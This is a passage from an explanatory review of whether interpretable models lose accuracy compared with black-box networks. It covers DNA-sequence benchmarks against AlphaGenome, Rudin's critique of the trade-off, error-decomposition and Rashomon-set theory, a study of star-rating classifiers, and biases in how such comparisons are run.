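GPT-5.4's features may have relied on prior knowledge of PTBP1's biology, so Saveliev and colleagues repeated the test without naming the protein. Only 6 of 3,569 proposed features then mentioned a protein of this kind, and a ten-feature linear model still reached an AUROC of 0.878. Four other language models also produced useful features. Prior knowledge of PTBP1 was therefore not necessary for proposing useful features, although general knowledge of how such proteins work probably helped.

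### Pretrained networks as the baseline

The CNN in these comparisons is a reasonable baseline for a laboratory with a few hundred or thousand sequences, but it isn't the strongest black box available. Saveliev and colleagues chose its architecture, layer sizes and learning rate with a small grid search, and trained it from scratch on each dataset. Its scores are averages over random seeds, whereas SeqMaestro could select from several kinds of model. As with text, a pretrained network could do much better, especially on the small datasets.

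AlphaGenome, a large network developed at Google DeepMind, predicts many laboratory measurements from DNA. In one experiment, Saveliev and colleagues collected 8,684 stretches of DNA that are accessible in either the brain or the limbs of human embryos, and trained models to predict which of the two each stretch came from.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ten features of a 256-letter sequence | 0.742 |
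| Ten of AlphaGenome's predicted measurements | 0.888 |
| All 1,617 of these predicted measurements | 0.949 |

The model with ten sequence features ranks 26% of pairs in the wrong order, about five times as many as the classifier that uses all of AlphaGenome's predictions. This is closer to a comparison with the best available model than to one between matched models. AlphaGenome used 16,384 letters around each site instead of 256 and was trained on data from many earlier experiments, so only part of the difference can come from making the model readable.

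The middle row is a kind of concept bottleneck, in which a linear model combines ten named inputs, such as the predicted binding of a certain protein in nerve cells. Its AUROC is 0.146 higher than that of the sequence features, but the network that computes the inputs is opaque. The inputs were also less informative about the cause. The sequence features implicated two families of proteins known to play roles in brain development, while most of AlphaGenome's ten selected measurements concerned proteins active in many tissues.

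Saveliev and colleagues also tried to imitate one of AlphaGenome's predictions with ten sequence features. The R² was 0.170, and boosted trees with all the candidate features reached only 0.198. The candidate features therefore did not capture most of what determines AlphaGenome's output, probably in part because they came only from the central 256 letters.

A readable method matches pretrained networks at identifying species from DNA barcodes, short stretches of DNA that differ between species. The standard program, BLAST, searches a library for the most similar known barcode and reports its species, much like a prototype classifier that keeps every training example. According to *BarcodeBERT* (2023), BLAST identified 99.7% of barcodes correctly, and three pretrained DNA transformers were about equally accurate. BLAST compares the letters directly, without an opaque encoder, so a user can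 check the match position by position. However, the transformer BarcodeBERT ran 55 times faster than BLAST. If a species is missing from the library, even the closest match gives the wrong name.

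## Whether a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is general

SeqMaestro matched a CNN on several biological tasks but did much worse on another. Results for text vary just as much. Many people still claim that more interpretable models are generally less accurate, while others call this a myth. Learning theory doesn't fully support either view, but it helps predict when restricting a model will lower its accuracy.

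### The rule and the objection

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma" and concluded that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. DARPA, a research agency of the US military, later published a chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that this chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She called it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. When her team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy significantly. Benchmarks such as SST-2 can't show this advantage because their data never change.

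Rudin's other main example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again. Three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offenses had similar error rates to COMPAS, a commercial score with over 130 factors. This comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin adds that standard machine learning methods are also no more accurate than interpretable ones on this task.

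Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and prior arrests. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability needn't lower accuracy. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) agrees that complex models aren't always more accurate. A later survey, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), says complex models can be more accurate when the pattern is complex and there are enough varied data to learn it.

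In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) further limits her claim to problems where the outcome is partly random. She writes that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing, which she considers non-noisy problems. The two sides therefore disagree less about text than the word "myth" suggests.

### Two sources of error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked some models in a larger class as interpretable, and that the learner must choose one of these. They then split a trained model's error into two parts:

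- The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class.
- The estimation error is the additional error from having to choose a model based on limited training data.

The difference between an interpretable model and an unrestricted one is then:

extra error = (increase in approximation error) + (change in estimation error)

Restricting a model class to interpretable models can't reduce approximation error, because the best interpretable model also belongs to the larger class. For example, a transformer that reads a whole review could learn to ignore all but one sentence, so the best full-text transformer is at least as accurate as the best one-sentence version. But the restriction can reduce estimation error. A larger class contains more models that fit the training data by luck, so training is more likely to select a bad one.

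Suppose the best interpretable model has an error rate of 10% and the best unrestricted model 6%. Suppose also that training on n examples adds 1/√n to the interpretable model's error and 5/√n to the other's. Then:

extra error = (0.10 − 0.06) + (1/√n − 5/√n) = 0.04 − 4/√n

| Training examples | Interpretable model's error | Unrestricted model's error | Extra error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 12.0% | 16.0% | −4.0 |
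| 10,000 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0 |
| 40,000 | 10.5% | 8.5% | +2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1% | 6.5% | +3.6 |

The restriction improves accuracy with fewer than 10,000 examples and lowers it with more. Several earlier results fit this pattern. SoPa and MuSeAM beat black-box models on small training sets, while SeqMaestro lost most clearly on its largest dataset.

A pretrained encoder needs fewer labelled examples because it has already learned from a large body of text. If pretraining reduced the 5 in the formula to 1.5, the two models would be equally accurate at about 156 examples, and the interpretable one would be less accurate with any more. This may partly explain why restrictions that helped small networks trained from scratch seldom clearly help pretrained ones.

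The square root in the example comes from an upper limit on the estimation error, so real errors can be smaller. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that if the best model in a class makes almost no errors, the limit can shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Suppose the larger class has a capacity (a measure of how many patterns it can fit) of 500 and contains a nearly perfect model, while the interpretable class has a capacity of 100 and doesn't. With n = 10,000 examples and ignoring constant factors, the limit is 500/10,000, or 5%, for the larger class and √(100/10,000), or 10%, for the interpretable class, so the interpretable class has no advantage in estimation.

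An accurate interpretable model can also exist but be impractical to find. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a rule with three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no algorithm can always learn such a rule in a reasonable time. An algorithm can efficiently learn an equivalent rule that combines many conditions of the form "A or B or C". But with 20 yes-or-no properties, there are 64,000 such conditions to choose from, so the result may be unreadable. A measured accuracy gap may therefore arise because the search failed to find an accurate interpretable model, not because none exists.

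The analysis also assumes that the set of interpretable models doesn't depend on the training data. ProSeNet breaks this assumption because its prototypes must be training examples, so the results on estimation error don't directly apply to it.

### Many equally good models

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes a trade-off as a situation where no interpretable model belongs to the set of accurate models. That set is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. For a class of models F, it is:

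{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ}

Here L(f) is the training error of model f, f̂ is the model with the lowest training error, and θ is the margin within which models count as equally good.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. In the most basic version of the argument, the simple models are a random sample of all models. If 1% of all models are in the Rashomon set and 500 models are simple, the chance that the set contains no simple model is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If only one model in 100,000 is in the set, that chance rises to 99.5%.

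Simple models aren't a random sample, so another version of the argument uses the distance between models, where close models make similar predictions. Suppose every model has a simple model within distance δ. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, it must contain a simple model. This argument requires the simple models to be spread throughout the larger class and the error to change smoothly from one model to the next.

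The researchers tested the idea on 38 classification datasets, most with 15 to 25 features. They estimated the size of each Rashomon set by sampling decision trees and trained five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees. Where the Rashomon set was large, the algorithms' training accuracies were within about five points of one another. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) bases a rule of thumb on this result: if very different algorithms perform about equally well, looking for a simple model is probably worthwhile.

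For text, whether interpretability reduces accuracy depends on the task. A bag of words is nearly as accurate as ProtoLens on DBPedia, but n-gram models are much less accurate than the best encoders on SST-2.

Three details limit what the Rashomon argument can show:

- The experiments used a margin θ of five points. An SST-2 classifier five points below the best encoders makes almost three times as many errors, yet it would count as equally good.
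- Even the "large" Rashomon sets made up only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of the sampled class. If simple models were a random sample, there would have to be about 10³⁹ of them before one was likely to be good. The argument therefore relies on simple models being well spread, which is hard to check.
- "Simple" means belonging to a smaller class, which doesn't guarantee that people can understand the model. Rounding a transformer's weights to a few possible values puts it in a much smaller class without making it any easier to read.

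Having many good models also causes a problem for post-hoc explanations. Madsen and colleagues note that two models with nearly the same accuracy can yield opposite explanations of the same feature's effect. They therefore trained a language model to use named concepts and, in scaling experiments, found no penalty that grew with compute.

### The effect of noisy labels

Many outcomes are partly random. Two people with the same record may differ in whether they are arrested again, and no model can predict that difference from the record. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how this randomness favors simple models. Noise makes the measured error vary more between samples, so models that fit the training data well do worse on new data. When analysts notice this, they switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models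 is good. In the paper's experiments with decision trees, the trees selected by cross-validation became shallower as noise was added.

Noise also shrinks the gap. If a random 20% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped, a model with true error e has a measured error of e + 0.2(1 − 2e). In the example above, the best models' error rates rise from 6% to 23.6% and from 10% to 26%, so the gap falls from 4 points to 2.4. Even if the estimation errors stayed the same, the unrestricted model would need about 28,000 examples to catch up, instead of 10,000. Noise would probably increase the estimation errors too, so it would need even more.

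Two customers can write nearly the same review while one gives three stars and the other four, so ratings on a five-star scale are much noisier than positive and negative labels. The theory therefore predicts smaller accuracy gaps for star ratings, at least in percentage points.

### From tables to raw text

These results don't prove that a readable model can match a transformer on raw text. In a table, someone has already chosen meaningful features, and a simple model only has to combine them. The features of a review are words, and a word's effect can depend on other words, as with negation, so bag-of-words models can't closely approximate every useful classifier. ExplaiNN loses accuracy for the same reason where different motifs interact.

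The results help explain why a readable last layer often loses so little accuracy. A fine-tuned encoder turns a review into a few hundred informative numbers, much like a row in a table with good features. Prototypes or a weighted sum can do nearly as well with these numbers as an ordinary output layer. Rudin's examples of simple models fit on an index card and use features with clear meanings, such as age or prior arrests. The encoder's features don't have such clear meanings, so a classifier with a readable last layer is only partly the kind of model she has in mind.

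The negation proof rules out only bag-of-words models. Other readable models might do better, so the results don't prove that readable text models must be less accurate.

### A comparison on product ratings

In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) compared 26 existing text classifiers. The classifiers predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews in four product categories. Each category had 10,000 reviews, split equally among the five ratings, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

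The researchers gave each model a Composite Interpretability score, where a higher score means less interpretable. Twenty experts rated each type of classifier from 1 to 5 for simplicity, transparency and explainability. The researchers divided each average rating by the highest for any model, then weighted each of the three at 0.2 and the number of parameters, scaled in the same way, at 0.4. The score of a system with several parts is the sum of their scores. For example, a system that combines TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are (0.50), with logistic regression (0.22) scores 0.72.

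The table shows the models that use TF-IDF, along with BERT and VADER, which scores sentiment using a fixed list of words and rules. Accuracies are averages over the four categories.

| Model | Score (higher is less interpretable) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.20 | 28.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 50.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.85 | 47.7% |
| Support vector machine | 0.95 | 50.7% |
| BERT | 1.00 | 54.6% |
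| Neural network | 1.07 | 50.8% |
| Logistic regression with BERT's rating | 1.72 | 55.4% |
| Naive Bayes with BERT's rating | 1.85 | 43.9% |
| Support vector machine with BERT's rating | 1.95 | 54.2% |
| Neural network with BERT's rating | 2.07 | 50.4% |

Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as interpretability rises. Atrey and colleagues describe a weak general trend with many exceptions, and that trend depends mostly on VADER. The correlation between the score and average accuracy is about 0.24 across all 26 models, but about 0.04 without VADER. VADER's low accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of interpretability, because VADER was designed for social media and wasn't trained on these ratings.

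Logistic regression and the neural network use the same features, and their average accuracies differ by only 0.3 points. Logistic regression is 4.1 points less accurate than BERT and makes about 9% more errors. This relative increase is much smaller than the one for n-gram models on SST-2, as one would expect with noisy labels.

The comparison with BERT isn't matched, however, because this version of BERT had been fine-tuned on other product reviews, while the logistic regression learned from the reviews in the study. The researchers also removed common words and punctuation. If they removed "not", which is on many standard lists of common words, and gave BERT the shortened text, they took away information that BERT could have used better than a bag-of-words model could.

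The interpretability score is also questionable. BERT has 183.7 million parameters and the neural network fewer than 70,000, so the parameter term is close to zero for every model except BERT. The researchers set the scores for TF-IDF and other text representations according to common perceptions. They then add the parts together, which gives naive Bayes with word vectors a score of 1.10 and ranks it as less interpretable than BERT. A different scoring rule could produce a different trend.

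The study doesn't include an LSTM, a CNN, or any model based on prototypes, selected passages or named concepts, so it is an independent test of simple text classifiers but not of most interpretable networks.

### Independent comparisons on tables

Other large comparisons use tabular data. The review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) covers 143 papers and 430 datasets. A generalized additive model computes a separate curve for each feature and adds them up. Neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, although this advantage narrowed over time. The error decomposition predicts the link with dataset size.

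Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They didn't include strong black boxes, so the study can't measure a loss of accuracy. In classification, no method was consistently best, and dataset characteristics didn't reliably predict which one would be. A study that tests only one interpretable design may therefore overestimate the accuracy lost to interpretability.

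Billa and colleagues also describe *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) as strong evidence against a general trade-off, though it focuses on additive models. However, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that black-box ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists across 16 tasks in drug research, although the difference in accuracy was limited.

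### Who runs the tests

Most measurements of interpretable text and sequence models come from the models' designers. Billa and colleagues warn that comparisons by a model's designers can favor the new model even if nobody intends it. Rudin recalls that papers used to be full of tables showing tiny improvements, which she attributes partly to uneven preprocessing or to repeating experiments until the desired result appeared.

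The measured accuracy gap can depend heavily on who runs the test. Hong and colleagues, who were proposing a competing model, found much larger gaps for ProSeNet on reviews than its designers had. Longer reviews and differences in tuning may each explain part of the discrepancy. The ProtoLens comparison made the accuracy cost look too small, because its black-box baseline was so weak that it lost to a bag-of-words model.

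Using a shared benchmark prevents researchers from choosing only datasets that suit their model. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested their own additive model on an existing collection of tabular datasets, where it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. They could still have tuned their model more carefully than others had tuned the competing methods.

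Even fair experiments can mislead if researchers publish only the successes. Suppose a restriction always lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, and each study measures the gap with a standard error of 0.7 points. About 24% of studies would then find no loss by chance. If only these were published, readers would see an average gain of 0.4 points. Nobody knows how many interpretable text classifiers researchers have abandoned because their accuracy was too low, so the size of this bias is unknown.

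Other biases can make interpretable models look less accurate than they could be. Rudin argues that belief in the trade-off discourages researchers from trying to build interpretable models, and that many researchers know deep learning but not interpretable methods. Comparisons may therefore use a weak interpretable model instead of the best one possible. She suggests requiring organizations that introduce black boxes for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would produce more comparisons by people who aren't promoting an interpretable model, but those people would have little reason to tune one well.
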